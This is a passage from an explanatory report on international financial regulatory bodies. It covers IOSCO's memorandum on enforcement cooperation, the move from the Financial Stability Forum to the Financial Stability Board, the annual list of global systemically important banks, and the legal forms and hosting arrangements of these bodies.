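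- obtain the records needed to reconstruct a trade, including bank and brokerage records and the identity of the customer, and find out who really owns a company or account;
- get these records even from people it doesn't regulate, such as a broker who never registered, and say what penalties they face if they refuse;
- take statements from people who may know something, at least if they agree to talk;
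- help a foreign regulator with insider dealing, market manipulation, the sale of new securities and the conduct of brokers, even if nobody has broken a law in the applicant's own country;
- pass on the information without secrecy laws getting in the way, and keep what it receives confidential.

The regulator does not need to hold every power itself. If only another government body can obtain bank records, the regulator can explain in its application how it would get them from that body.

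The secretariat then checks that the application is complete and assigns it to one of seven verification teams, made up of enforcement specialists from member agencies. IOSCO tries to balance the teams by region, language and type of legal system, and a team with a conflict of interest passes the case to another. The reviewers are not experts in the applicant's law, so they often ask the applicant questions, and the process usually takes several months.

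The team shows the applicant its draft report and then sends the report to the Screening Group, which represents the existing signatories. If the group intends to recommend refusal, it tells the applicant which provisions are not met and offers a hearing. Three people make the final decision: the chairs of the IOSCO Board, the Growth and Emerging Markets Committee and the group of signatories that monitors the memorandum. The applicant can appeal to the Board.

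An authority that fails the checks can go on a second list, Appendix B, if it commits in writing to seek the powers it lacks. It may keep its listing confidential. It also receives an exact account of which of its laws fall short, which it can take to its finance ministry or parliament. Once the law has changed, it applies again and goes through the same checks. Many securities regulators want stronger powers anyway, so a refusal from IOSCO can help them get what they have been asking for at home.

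If a signatory thinks another has become less willing or able to help, it can also raise the matter with the rest. The three chairs can then end that signatory's participation after hearing its side.

### How the memorandum spread

Few authorities signed at first. Egli Costi counts 24 signatories in October 2003 and 29 at the end of 2005. In 2005 the members resolved that every authority with primary responsibility for securities should either sign or commit to seeking the necessary powers by 1 January 2010. Investment Executive's *Six more countries join fight against cross-border market misconduct*, from about the time of that deadline, reports 67 signatories and another 43 jurisdictions that had been screened but still had obstacles to remove. Roughly four in ten of those screened had not yet passed, which suggests that the screening was a real test.

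IOSCO then increased the pressure. It agreed on a public watch list, and from 2013 it published the progress of those that hadn't signed. CMS's *IOSCO* (2013), a law firm's note, describes a resolution of September 2013 to gradually limit non-signatories' influence on key decisions, on the ground that they offered potential safe havens for wrongdoers. New applicants for ordinary membership now have to sign first, although authorities that were already ordinary members kept their status. By the end of 2024 the memorandum had 130 signatories out of 157 eligible members. IOSCO counts seven ordinary members that had still not signed, six of them on Appendix B. (Its figures are slightly off, since it also counts 125 ordinary members that had signed, which with the seven makes 132 and not 129.)

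The next table gives the number of signatories, the number of possible pairs among them and the number of requests they sent each other. The figures for 2003 and 2013 come from Egli Costi, and those for 2024 from IOSCO. The figures for 2021 come from Mondo Visione's *The IOSCO MMoU* (2022), a release for the memorandum's twentieth anniversary. Its signatory count is for 2022.

| Year | Signatories | Possible pairs | Requests that year |
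|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 24 | 276 | 56 |
| 2013 | 99 | 4,851 | 2,658 |
| 2021 | 129 | 8,256 | 5,532 |
| 2024 | 130 | 8,385 | Over 6,300 |

Requests grew 47-fold between 2003 and 2013, while the number of signatories only quadrupled. Much of the difference arose because the number of possible pairs of signatories grew nearly 18-fold. Requests per pair also grew about 2.7-fold, so members were using the memorandum more. The count of requests doesn't show how fast or how fully anyone answered them. The 2024 figure may be slightly inflated by comparison because it includes exchanges under a newer agreement.

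Pressure probably explains only part of the faster growth after 2005. Changing a secrecy law takes years, so some of the authorities that joined in 2008 or 2010 may have started changing theirs before anyone set a deadline. Joining also became more attractive as more authorities signed, because a new signatory could ask all the others for help. Egli Costi thinks that regulators were interested mainly because the memorandum helped them enforce their own laws, and that the pressure helped them persuade their governments.

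### Starting wide or starting narrow

The founders of a regulator club have to choose between admitting many members under weak rules and admitting few under strong ones. IOSCO admitted almost any securities regulator, promised each a vote and asked very little in return. It took 19 years from the Quito decision to produce an agreement that regulators had to qualify to sign. The Basel Committee, which started with twelve countries, set a numerical minimum standard after 13 years.

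Whether a wide or a small group works better depends a good deal on what the rule is for. A wide group suits exchanging evidence, because each extra member leaves wrongdoers one fewer place to hide and adds little burden for the others. A capital minimum tempts each government to go easy on its own firms, so it has a better chance in a small group whose members can watch each other and shut outsiders out of their markets. Even then, the members need a reason to agree, which the SEC did not have in 1992.

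Starting with a broad membership also makes it harder to tighten the rules later. Members who joined on easy terms have votes and expect to keep them, which is presumably why IOSCO let its existing ordinary members stay without signing. A club that starts small can set its terms before admitting others, but it then needs enough market power to make outsiders follow them.

IOSCO has since combined the two approaches by keeping its membership open while offering a stricter agreement to members that qualify. *IOSCO EMMOU*, a page by Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission, describes the Enhanced Memorandum of 2017, which adds the power to share auditors' working papers and telephone and internet records, to compel people to attend interviews and to advise on freezing assets. IOSCO wants every signatory of the older memorandum to sign this one eventually. Three more authorities signed it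 in May 2025, bringing the total to 30, according to Securities Commission Malaysia's *SC Signs IOSCO’s Enhanced Multilateral MOU for Greater Cross-Border Assistance*. The first memorandum had more than twice as many signatories after about the same number of years. The newer one requires powers that many legislatures are more reluctant to grant, and for now its signatories can still use the older one with everyone else.

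## How the Financial Stability Forum became the Financial Stability Board

By the late 1990s bank supervisors, securities regulators and insurance supervisors each had their own club, but nobody was responsible for the financial system as a whole. In 1997 and 1998 foreign lenders pulled their money out of Thailand, Indonesia and South Korea, and the three countries' currencies collapsed. Russia defaulted on its debts in August 1998. A month later Long-Term Capital Management, an American hedge fund (a lightly regulated investment fund for wealthy clients), came so close to failing that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought its lenders together to rescue it.

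On 3 October 1998 the G7 finance ministers and central bank governors asked Hans Tietmeyer, the president of the Bundesbank, how the various bodies could work together better. His February report, *International Cooperation and Coordination in the Area of Financial Market Supervision* (Tietmeyer 1999), found that national authorities, the IMF and the clubs all collected information on parts of the system, but none had enough to judge the risks to the whole. Suppose a hedge fund borrows $2 billion from each of 20 banks in six countries. Each supervisor sees only the loans made by banks in its own country, which those banks can afford to lose, so nobody sees that the fund owes $40 billion and would have to sell its investments quickly if prices fell.

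Tietmeyer also wanted someone to look for gaps in the international standards, and he thought emerging economies would be more committed to standards they had helped to write. But he wrote that "sweeping institutional changes are not needed." He proposed that the G7 convene a Financial Stability Forum, small enough for a real discussion, to replace the temporary groups it kept setting up.

Some governments had wanted more. European Sources Online describes the German plan as building on a proposal by Gordon Brown, the British finance minister, and as a retreat from Germany's earlier attempts to manage the world's currency markets. When the ministers approved the Forum in Bonn on 20 February 1999, The Independent reported that they were making little progress towards the "new financial architecture" they had talked about. The Forum was probably easy to approve because it took no power away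 from anyone.

### Who sat in the Forum

Each G7 country had three seats on the Forum, for its finance ministry, its central bank and its main supervisor. The IMF, the World Bank, the Basel Committee, IOSCO and the insurance supervisors' association had two each. The BIS, the OECD and two committees of central bank experts had one each. The G7 countries held 21 of the 35 seats, and the countries where the crisis had begun held none. The G7's *Communiqué of G-7 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (1999) called the Forum "a step toward broader participation". A few other financial centres, such as Hong Kong and Singapore, later joined.

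Including finance ministries was new. The Basel Committee consisted of central bankers and supervisors, who can change a capital rule but can't introduce a bill in parliament. According to the Financial Stability Forum's *Announcement of the First Meeting of the FSF, Washington* (1999), the members first met on 14 April at the IMF. The G7 had appointed Andrew Crockett, the general manager of the BIS, as chairman for an initial term of three years. Tietmeyer had suggested two meetings a year and a small secretariat at the BIS.

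The Forum could discuss weaknesses in the financial system, set up working groups, recommend action and report to the G7. Its founding documents did not commit members to carry out its recommendations. In early 2000 the G7 ministers were waiting for its advice on hedge funds, capital flows and offshore financial centres. If the Forum concluded that an offshore centre supervised its banks badly, it had to rely on the IMF, the Basel Committee or individual governments to act.

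### Why the G20 replaced it

In November 2008, two months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the G20 leaders called on the Forum to take in more members. By April 2009 they had decided to replace it. The Financial Stability Board's *History of the FSB* refers to a broad consensus for putting the Forum on "stronger institutional ground", but does not explain in detail what had been wrong with the Forum. The best guide to what the leaders thought was wrong is what they changed. They brought in the large emerging economies, made members promise to apply international standards, and enlarged the staff.

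The Forum also left unfinished some of the work it was set up to do. In 1999 Tietmeyer had asked for early-warning indicators and for a decision on whether to regulate firms that nobody supervised, such as hedge funds. Ten years later, the G20's *Declaration on Strengthening the Financial System* (2009) called for regular early-warning exercises and promised that hedge funds or their managers would have to register.

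The Forum does not deserve all the blame for the crisis. American and British regulators and finance ministries belonged to it from the start and could have acted on their own authority. An early warning is of little use unless someone is prepared to restrain profitable firms during a boom, and a larger secretariat would not have changed that. The Forum also produced some useful work, including principles on bankers' pay that G20 leaders endorsed in London. It had no power over its members, which was a weakness, but it is hard to show that a stronger body would have prevented the crisis.

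### From London to Los Cabos

The London declaration of 2 April 2009 re-established the Forum as the Financial Stability Board (FSB), with a wider mandate and membership. The next day the BIS's *Financial Stability Forum re-established as the Financial Stability Board* (2009) set out how it would work. A plenary of all members would make the decisions, a steering committee would guide the work between meetings, and a full-time secretary general would run a larger secretariat in Basel. The new members were the G20 countries that had not belonged to the Forum, plus Spain and the European Commission.

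The FSB started work at once and held plenary meetings in June and September. On 25 September the G20 leaders endorsed its Charter at their summit in Pittsburgh. The FSB's chairman at the time was Mario Draghi, governor of the Bank of Italy (Financial Stability Board, 2009).

Between April and September the wording became gentler. Under the London declaration, the FSB was to "identify and oversee" action needed to address weaknesses, the same phrase the G7 had used for the Forum. The Charter changed this to "identify and review". Under the April notice the chair would choose the steering committee, but under the Charter the plenary chooses it on the chair's proposal. The April texts committed members to twelve key international standards, while the Charter refers more generally to international financial standards. Each change matters little alone, but all of them give members more freedom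 or control. The Charter's final article states that it creates no legal rights or obligations.

The leaders asked for a more permanent body at their Cannes summit in November 2011 and endorsed a revised Charter at Los Cabos, Mexico, on 19 June 2012. The FSB became an association under Swiss law in January 2013. The table compares the Forum that Tietmeyer designed and the G7 adopted with the FSB under the 2009 Charter and under the revised Charter (Financial Stability Board, 2012).

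| | Forum, 1999 | FSB, 2009 | FSB, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | G7 countries and international bodies | 24 countries and territories, the European Central Bank, the European Commission and 10 international bodies | The same, plus six regional groups through which non-members can comment |
| Reports to | G7 ministers and governors | G20 leaders in practice; the Charter has no article on it | G20 leaders, ministers and governors, at regular intervals |
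| Mandate | Assess weaknesses, identify and oversee action, exchange information | Also monitor how members meet standards, review the standard setters' work and help to plan for the failure of large international firms | Also write standards itself where no other body covers the subject or several do |
| Secretariat | Small, at the BIS | Larger, at the BIS, with a full-time secretary general | The same, with a budget committee and some permanent staff |
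| Steering committee | None; Tietmeyer suggested a small group around the chairman | Meets at least four times a year | The same job, with 11 more seats |
| Members' commitments | None stated | Apply international standards, keep the financial sector open and accept periodic peer reviews | Also take part in monitoring; the FSB reports on how far members comply |
| Authority over standard setters | They sit as members | They report to the FSB but keep their independence | The FSB also coordinates their policy work |

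The membership commitments were the largest formal change. The G7 ministers' October 1998 declaration, which also extended Tietmeyer's task, had mentioned peer review, but the Forum's mandate did not. From 2009, a country that wanted a seat had to agree to let officials from other members examine its rules and publish their findings. The FSB's first such review began that December and looked at how members were applying the principles on pay.

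The FSB gained much less authority over the standard setters. It can ask the Basel Committee to explain its plans and point out a gap between banking and securities rules, but it can't order the Committee to change a standard, and the Charter protects the Committee's independence. The FSB's own decisions need a consensus of the plenary, so any member that objects strongly enough can hold one up.

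### How a bank gets on the list

The FSB's best-known product is a list of banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide, although neither version of its Charter mentions a list. In the London declaration, G20 leaders asked the IMF and the FSB for guidelines on judging whether an institution was systemically important. In November 2011 the FSB published policies for such institutions and its first list of banks. Since 2012 it has sorted the banks into groups called buckets, each with its own capital surcharge, and it updates the list every November.

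BNP Paribas, a French bank, moved up a bucket in 2026. It happened in this order:

1. BNP Paribas and the other large banks in the sample report figures for the end of 2025 on thirteen indicators.
2. The Basel Committee's method turns the figures into scores. For each indicator it divides the bank's figure by the total for the sample, so a bank with 3% of the total scores three times as much as one with 1%.
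3. Thresholds set by the Committee place the bank in a bucket according to its overall score.
4. The FSB consults the Committee and national authorities and publishes the list on 25 November 2026. BNP Paribas moves from the second bucket to the third, and its surcharge rises from 1.5% to 2% of risk-weighted assets.
5. The French supervisor notifies BNP Paribas that the 2% will apply from 1 January 2028.

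For every €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, the surcharge rises from €1.5 billion to €2 billion, and the bank has about a year to meet the higher requirement. A bank that moves down the list can use its lower surcharge immediately, unless its national authority delays the change. The Japanese bank MUFG dropped from 1.5% to 1% on the same list, according to *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises* (Gandel, 2026).

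The full list has 29 banks, and JPMorgan Chase is the only one in the 2.5% bucket. The authorities try to keep the top bucket, at 3.5%, empty to deter further growth, according to the Hungarian financial outlet Portfolio's *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026).

The extra capital BNP Paribas must hold because of its move is smaller than the headline suggests. France also sets a buffer for banks that matter to its own economy, and only the higher of the two counts. Figures in Boursorama's *BNP Paribas maintenu sur la liste G-SIB de l'ACPR* (2026) make it possible to compare them:

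| From 1 January | Global surcharge | French buffer | What the bank must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.5% | 1.75% | 1.75% |
| 2028 | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The combined requirement therefore rises by 0.25 percentage points, not 0.5. It would reach 2% in 2028 even if the bank had stayed in its old bucket, unless the French supervisor raised the domestic buffer because of the global one.

The move does affect the bank's leverage requirement, which doesn't depend on risk weights but includes half of the global surcharge. The requirement would rise from 3.85% to 4.1% in 2028, assuming the other parts stay the same and the bank keeps its place in 2027. At the bank's September 2026 leverage ratio of 4.44%, its margin would shrink from 0.59 to 0.34 percentage points, giving it a reason to be careful about expanding.

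### What the list shows about the FSB's power

The FSB publishes the list, but the Basel Committee devised the method, and national authorities impose the surcharge. The Basel Committee (2025) also publishes each bank's indicators, so outsiders can check the scores. If the FSB stopped publishing the list, the Committee could probably produce an almost identical one. In the United States, the Federal Reserve sets its own surcharges for the eight American banks on the list, and the FSB cannot overrule it.

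But the Forum would have had trouble producing the same list, because five of the 29 banks are Chinese and one is Spanish, and neither country was a member. Its mostly G7 officials could have calculated the Chinese banks' scores, but they would have been asking China to impose a surcharge that no Chinese official had discussed. As FSB members, the Chinese authorities had promised to apply international standards and had taken part in the decision.

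The fixed calendar probably helps too. The FSB publishes its list every November whether or not anyone is worried about banks, and a government that wanted its bank left off would have to argue against a published formula. Three banks changed buckets in 2025 and two did in 2026. The Financial Stability Board's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025) attributes the 2025 changes largely to shifts in the banks' activities, above all to how complex their business had become.

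Banks on the list must also have enough shares and long-term debt that the authorities can write off, or convert into shares, when the bank is failing, so that investors bear the losses instead of taxpayers. The FSB wrote this standard itself in 2015, and the Basel Committee followed with rules on how to treat one bank's holdings of another bank's debt of this kind. The standard is a good example of the role set out in the 2012 Charter, since it concerns capital, bankruptcy law and investors together. Banks began to meet it in stages from January 2019, more than seven years after the first list.

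Regulators have been slower to plan for a bank's failure than to measure its importance. In June 2012 the Financial Stability Board reported that 24 of the 29 listed banks had a crisis management group, in which their home and host authorities meet, but said that much work remained on the plans themselves. Credit Suisse, a Swiss bank, had been on the list for more than a decade, which meant more capital and more planning. When it got into trouble in March 2023, the Swiss government improvised a rescue instead of using the plan prepared for winding it up. The government arranged for a rival, UBS, to buy Credit Suisse with public guarantees.

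### Advantages of working for the G20

The strongest argument for having heads of government behind a club is that they speed up its work. The London declaration told the Basel Committee to produce guidelines on the definition of capital by the end of 2009 and recommendations on minimum levels in 2010. The Committee published Basel III in December 2010, twenty months after the summit. The 1988 Accord had taken more than four years from when Volcker presented his plan to the Committee. Some of the difference came from the crisis, because supervisors who had just watched their banks fail needed less persuading. But a deadline set by a president or prime minister is awkward to miss, and officials who want a rule can cite it to reluctant colleagues at home.

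Political backing also widened the membership quickly. The G7 had said in 1999 that it expected to include more countries over time, but ten years later China, India and Brazil still had no seat. The G20 leaders gave them seats within five months of their first summit. All three governments belonged to the G20, so they were unlikely to hand the work to a body that excluded them.

The case is weaker on resources. The leaders asked for "enhanced capacity", but the members decided against a membership fee and chose to continue relying on the BIS for all of the Board's funding, according to the Financial Stability Board's *Report to the G20 Los Cabos Summit on Strengthening FSB Capacity* (2012). The secretariat still has fewer than 40 people.

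### Its price

Leaders who set up a body also give it extra tasks. Besides bank capital, the London declaration gave the FSB work on hedge funds and on countries that ignored international standards. By 2012 the G20 had added consumer protection, credit ratings and a system for identifying companies in financial transactions. Each task was worth doing, but together they spread a small staff thinly over subjects the leaders cared about at the time.

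The G20 leaders' governments also became more involved in the day-to-day work. When the FSB rebuilt its steering committee in January 2012, it added executive-branch officials from the five countries with the most important financial sectors and from the countries holding the past, present and next G20 presidencies. These officials can tell the committee early what their ministers will accept, but they can also stop an idea before the supervisors have finished working on it.

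Political interest also fades. Hal Scott, a Harvard law professor, warned FSB members in Mexico City in April 2012 that as memories of 2008 receded, coordination tended to give way to the immediate interests of national regulators and to local politics (Scott 2012, *A Medium Term (5-10 Year) Vision for the Financial Stability Board*). One of his examples was the G20 leaders' agreement that standard derivatives should go through clearing houses, which stand between buyer and seller and cover the loss if one fails to pay. The United States and the EU each planned to let its firms use a foreign clearing house only if it judged the foreign rules equivalent to its own. If the United States accepted the European rules but the EU rejected the American ones, every transatlantic trade would have to clear in Europe. If neither accepted the other's rules, there might be nowhere to clear those trades.

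Other rules came from outside the programme. The Volcker Rule, part of the American reforms after the crisis, barred banks, including foreign banks operating in the United States, from trading on their own account. It exempted trading in US government bonds but not in other countries' bonds. Scott wanted governments to send the FSB any draft rule with effects abroad, so that other members could comment before it came into force. The Charter that the leaders endorsed two months later added more monitoring of what members had agreed to do, but did not require them to submit draft rules.

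Scott was arguing for a stronger FSB, so he had reason to stress the danger. The record since then supports him more on the adoption of rules than on the FSB's own activity. In 2025 and 2026 the FSB was still publishing its bank list, and its *Press Releases* cover problems in short-term secured lending markets and plans to make failing firms easier to wind up. It also warned about frontier AI in 2026. Meanwhile, many Basel Committee members were behind on the last Basel III rules, some because they were waiting for the United States.

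The parts of the financial system that worried Tietmeyer in 1999 have also grown. The FSB's annual survey found that financial firms other than banks held $256.8 trillion in assets in 2024, after a year in which those assets grew twice as fast as the banking sector's. These firms include insurers, pension funds and hedge funds, and many pose little danger. But the bank surcharge doesn't apply to them, and stricter rules for banks may have pushed some lending to them. The FSB can now measure this part of the system far better than the Forum could, but rules for it still depend on national regulators, who feel less pressure from their leaders than in 2009.

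## Choosing a legal form and a host without a treaty

A club of regulators must become a *legal person* to own property, sign contracts or go to court, and it can do that without a treaty. The FSB had a charter, a chairman and a secretariat from April 2009 but did not become a legal person until January 2013. Before then, it could warn governments about their banks, but it could not have rented an office in its own name. IOSCO became a legal person in 1987, and the Basel Committee still is not one after more than fifty years.

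The table compares the three clubs with the BIS, the only one of the four based on a treaty. Its sources are the Basel Committee's Charter, the FSB's *Articles of Association of the Financial Stability Board* (2013), the BIS's *Basic Texts* (2019) and, for IOSCO, mainly Marcacci.

| | Basel Committee | FSB | IOSCO | BIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding text | Charter approved by the Group of Governors and Heads of Supervision | Charter for its policy work; Articles of Association of 28 January 2013 for its legal existence | By-laws, recognised by a Quebec Act of 1987 and a Spanish law of December 1999 | Hague Convention of 20 January 1930, with a Swiss charter and statutes |
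| Legal personality | None | Association under the Swiss Civil Code | Non-profit body in Quebec, then a "public utility association" in Spain | Company limited by shares |
| Who employs the staff | Mostly members, which lend officials to a secretariat at the BIS | The BIS, apart from one or two people on loan | IOSCO, with some officials on loan | The BIS |
| Who pays | The BIS provides the secretariat | The BIS, almost entirely | Members, through annual contributions | The BIS, from its banking business |
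| Immunities | None of its own | Those it gets by operating under the BIS's agreement with Switzerland | Whatever Spain grants it | Exemption from many taxes; no seizure of its property in peace or war |
| How members leave | No rule; they can stop taking part | At any time | Under the by-laws | By transferring their shares, which needs the BIS's consent |

The treaty protects the BIS from its host country. In 1930 Switzerland promised six other governments that it would give the BIS a charter with the force of law and would not repeal or amend it without their agreement. The BIS's statutes apply even where they conflict with a later Swiss law, and any dispute with Switzerland over the charter goes to an arbitral tribunal. A bank needs such guarantees when it holds other countries' gold, but a committee that produces reports has much less to lose.

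A Quebec act gave IOSCO the legal personality to make contracts, own property and sue, but left its committees and voting to its own by-laws. Spain did much the same in a general law on tax and administrative matters, so IOSCO could move from Montreal to Madrid without changing how it was organized.

The FSB has two founding texts, a Charter and Articles of Association, because its members wanted it to be a legal person but did not want its policy decisions to be legally binding. An association's decisions ordinarily bind its members, so the Articles cover only administrative matters, such as the budget and the auditor, and leave policy to the Charter. Article 10 adds that policy decisions create no rights or obligations under the Articles either.

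### What the non-binding clauses do

The Basel Committee's Charter says that the Committee's decisions "do not have legal force." The Financial Stability Board's Charter ends by stating that it "is not intended to create any legal rights or obligations." These disclaimers have three practical effects.

Founding a body without a treaty keeps parliaments out of the process. A treaty binds a whole country, so in most democracies the legislature has to approve it, and a bank supervisor can't sign one alone. *The International Financial Cooperation* (Hüpkes, 2012), an article by an adviser at the FSB, gives an example of how a treaty can fail. After the Second World War, governments agreed to create an International Trade Organisation, but it never came into being. The World Trade Organization (WTO) opened in 1995, about half a century later.

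They also make the texts easy to change. The FSB's revised Charter of 2012 took effect less than eight months after the G20 leaders asked for a stronger body. Changing any of the twelve protected articles of the BIS's statutes takes two thirds of its board, a majority of its general meeting, a Swiss law and the consent of the governments that signed the Convention. This has happened three times since 1930, in 1969, 1975 and 2016. Even so, the governing bodies of the IMF, the World Bank and the OECD had to endorse the new FSB Charter separately.

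Finally, no international court can rule on what a Basel standard requires, so members have to settle disagreements among themselves. Officials can therefore agree to a text without worrying about how a judge might read it in ten years. The drawback, Ortino argues in *The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Post-crisis International Governance*, is that a country can depart from a standard without legal penalty, which makes it easier for domestic interests to win when the country applies it. Clubs have to rely on peer review and market pressure to encourage compliance.

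A binding text might not have held, however. The treaty that created the IMF obliged its members to keep their exchange rates fixed. When this became too burdensome for the major industrial countries in the early 1970s, they let their currencies float, and the members then amended the treaty to allow it.

### What the BIS supplies

A host can cover nearly all of a body's costs, as the BIS does for the FSB. According to the FSB (2026), its directly attributable costs in the year to March 2026 were CHF 15.2 million, of which the BIS paid CHF 14.9 million, or 98%. The rest was mostly the value of staff lent by the IMF and the Hong Kong Monetary Authority. The FSB has 38 staff on average, all employed by the BIS or the institution that lent them. The CHF 15.2 million excludes the offices, meeting rooms, computers, and accounting and personnel services that the BIS provides free of charge.

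The BIS also shares its legal protection with the FSB. When the members planned the FSB's incorporation, they decided it would get the immunities it needed by operating under the BIS's 1987 Headquarters Agreement, which sets out the BIS's legal status in Switzerland. One benefit is that Switzerland doesn't tax the salaries of FSB staff on BIS contracts. The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, so the BIS reimburses American staff for that tax, which cost CHF 1.6 million last year.

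Confidentiality is harder to measure, and much of it in Basel is habit. The BIS's charter adds some legal backing by protecting the bank's property from seizure. The drafters in 1930 were probably thinking of gold and deposits, but the wording is broad enough that it may also cover files.

The FSB's 25 member jurisdictions could easily afford to fund it themselves. If they split the CHF 15.2 million equally, each would pay about CHF 600,000 a year, and somewhat more once the FSB had to rent offices. But each government would have to find the money in its own budget every year, and a large contributor could threaten to stop paying. Because the BIS provides the money, no single member can make that threat.

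### What hosting costs

The obvious drawback is that the FSB depends on the BIS. Their agreement renews automatically every five years unless one side gives at least a year's notice. The current term ends in January 2028, so the BIS could end the agreement by giving notice before January 2027. Nothing suggests that it wants to, but if the agreement ended, the FSB would have no staff, premises or savings of its own. In 2012 the FSB's Charter made its budget committee responsible for looking for ways to supplement the BIS's money, but the BIS still provided 96% of the FSB's funding in the year to March 2025 and 98% the year after.

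Central banks also have more weight than the membership list suggests. Only central banks, or institutions standing in for them, can vote at the BIS, and their votes are proportional to the shares first issued in their countries. The FSB's members include finance ministries and securities regulators, but central banks fund their joint work. All five people who have chaired the FSB since 2009 were senior central bankers. The FSB's members appoint the chair, so the BIS's role as host is at most part of the explanation. The FSB's Charter also requires its staff to owe their duty entirely to the FSB, whoever pays them.

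A host can also affect who attends. *Institutions represented on the BCBS*, the Basel Committee's list of members, notes that the Russian central bank's access to all BIS meetings and services is suspended. The Committee's Charter has no procedure for suspending a member, and the Committee decides by consensus, so it would have had trouble suspending the Russian central bank itself if Russia had objected. The FSB, by contrast, reports that the Russian authorities "have agreed not to participate" for the time being. The BIS's decision probably spared the Committee a difficult argument, but it also means that the host can keep a member out of the Committee's meetings.

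The oldest complaint about this arrangement is its lack of accountability. The Basel Committee reports to the Group of Governors and Heads of Supervision, whose members run the institutions that send delegates to the Committee. Alexander argued in 2003 that the Committee's structure lacked accountability and political legitimacy, and that this was one reason its standards were poor. He thought an arrangement that suited the G10 countries was no longer adequate once countries without a seat had little choice but to follow the rules. Defenders usually reply that each delegate is accountable at home, but that doesn't help a country with no delegate. The FSB is somewhat more accountable because it publishes audited accounts and reports regularly to the G20. Neither body has to persuade a parliament to renew its budget, and that may be the most effective check that hosting removes.

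### Why the FSB did not become a treaty organisation

In September 2009 Timothy Geithner, the US Treasury secretary, called the FSB a "fourth pillar" of world economic governance, alongside the IMF, the World Bank and the WTO. Unlike those three, the FSB was not created by a treaty, and its legal status remained unsettled. In April 2011 a council of fifteen independent experts published proposals on the FSB's mandate, capacity and governance in a report that Scott later presented to the FSB.

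A treaty would have given the FSB permanence, its own immunities and perhaps its own income. Governments would also have had to defend it in their parliaments, which would have answered part of Alexander's criticism. The legal scholar Rosa Lastra, whom Ortino cites, argued for a narrower change. She thought bodies like the Basel Committee wrote rules well enough and should keep doing so, but that surveillance and enforcement needed new legal arrangements.

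The FSB (2012) told the leaders that a treaty organisation was not appropriate "at this juncture" and recommended an association under Swiss law. Its report didn't argue the point at length, but it listed what the members wanted to keep, including flexibility, consensus and a mixture of different kinds of institution. That mixture would have been awkward under a treaty. States and international organisations can sign treaties, but the FSB's members also include individual regulators, the private board that writes international accounting standards, and the Basel Committee, which is not a legal person.

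The members decided that the FSB would first use the BIS's immunities and consider after about five years whether to negotiate its own agreement with Switzerland "or go beyond this". More than thirteen years after it was incorporated, the FSB still works under the BIS arrangement. This suggests that the simple form has been good enough for the members, though it could equally mean that nobody wanted to reopen the question.

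Ortino argues that informal bodies last because adjusting them is easier than starting again, and because soft law can keep up with fast-changing markets. He adds that bank standards are harder to write into a treaty than trade rules, because they require countries to align their detailed domestic regulations, whereas trade treaties mostly remove barriers. He quotes the scholar Douglas Arner, who found "very limited interest" in hard law for finance outside the European Union.

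The years from 2009 to 2012 were probably the best chance for a treaty. Leaders were meeting regularly, the damage from the financial crisis was recent, and voters were angry with banks. The governments still chose an association that any member can leave at will, so most of them evidently didn't want to be bound. They also had reasonable grounds for caution. Critics blame Basel II, the standard in place before the crisis, for relying on credit ratings and on banks' own estimates of their risks, and a treaty would have made it harder to replace. Binding law helps when the rule is right and countries are tempted to evade it, but in 2012 nobody could be confident that the rules were right.

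### What lawyers call these bodies, and when it matters

Lawyers usually reserve the term *international organisation* for a body that a treaty, or some other act under international law, has created as a separate legal person. The BIS qualifies, although it is also a share company and had private shareholders until 2001. Marcacci argues that IOSCO is not a proper international organisation because it has no founding treaty, and calls it a private organisation made up mostly of public authorities. IOSCO's by-laws don't define its legal nature. Ortino holds that the Basel Committee is neither an international organisation nor a legal person, and that its members' agreements are not formally a source of law.

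These clubs are perhaps best understood as contract-like in their internal administration and political in their standards. IOSCO's members owe annual contributions, and its by-laws provide for sanctions on members that repeatedly fail to pay. The FSB's Articles have legal effect as the statutes of a Swiss association. The Basel Committee has almost no contract-like administration. The standards themselves don't work well as contracts between agencies, because a contract requires an intention to be legally bound and the charters disclaim one.

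The labels make little difference to a bank that wants to challenge a standard. For example, a bank might believe its capital surcharge is wrong because the Basel Committee's method is flawed and the FSB has put the bank in the wrong part of the list.

1. It can't sue the Basel Committee, which has no legal personality. A claim against the BIS as host would run into the BIS's own legal protections.
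2. It can try to sue the FSB, which accepts that it may face legal claims. But the FSB's decisions create no legal rights, and it has no assets to pay damages with. Its members are not liable for its debts and keep their own immunity. The BIS has promised only "reasonable efforts" to support it.
3. It can challenge the national authority that actually imposes the surcharge, in that country's courts and under that country's law. This is the only route with a real prospect of success.

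Legal personality matters more in everyday business. After the G20 asked for a worldwide system to identify companies in financial transactions, the FSB founded a Swiss foundation to run it, the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation. The FSB appointed the first directors and can still appoint or remove a director at any time. The Basel Committee could have recommended such a foundation but couldn't have founded it, because the committee has no legal personality.

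Legal form matters even less when a member wants to leave. An FSB member can withdraw at any time, but it usually has no need to, because Article 10 lets it stand aside from any activity or decision that conflicts with its own law or policy while the others go ahead. The Basel Committee's Charter has no exit clause, but a member that stopped attending would break no law. It would lose its say in the standards, and its banks would still need licences from supervisors in New York and London who follow those standards. This considerable deterrent would be much the same under any legal form.

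### Which form suits which need

The choice of legal form and host depends mainly on what the body has to do in its own name and what it would lose if its host or a large member turned against it.

- If the members only need to meet, compare practices and agree texts, a committee with a written charter is enough. It needs a host that can sign contracts for it, and it should still write down how it would suspend a member.
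- If the body has to sign contracts, set up other organisations or appear in its own name, it should become an association under the host country's law. Keeping the policy work in a separate, non-binding charter, as the FSB does, avoids turning its recommendations into legal obligations.
- If many agencies want to join and no wealthy host is available, an association can charge fees and employ its own staff, as IOSCO does. The founders need to decide early what happens to members that don't pay.
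- If the body will hold money, or sensitive material that a court or government might try to seize, it needs immunity. Working under an established host's agreement is the quickest way to get it, and an agreement of its own with the host country is the next step.
- If members must be bound even when a rule becomes costly to them, only a treaty will do it in law. The founders should expect it to take years and may end up with nothing, and a large member may still force a change in the terms.
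- If one host supplies nearly everything, the agreement should run for several years and require long notice before either side ends it. The FSB gets at least a year's notice, which is not long to replace 38 staff and a building.

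## Getting standards applied without legal force

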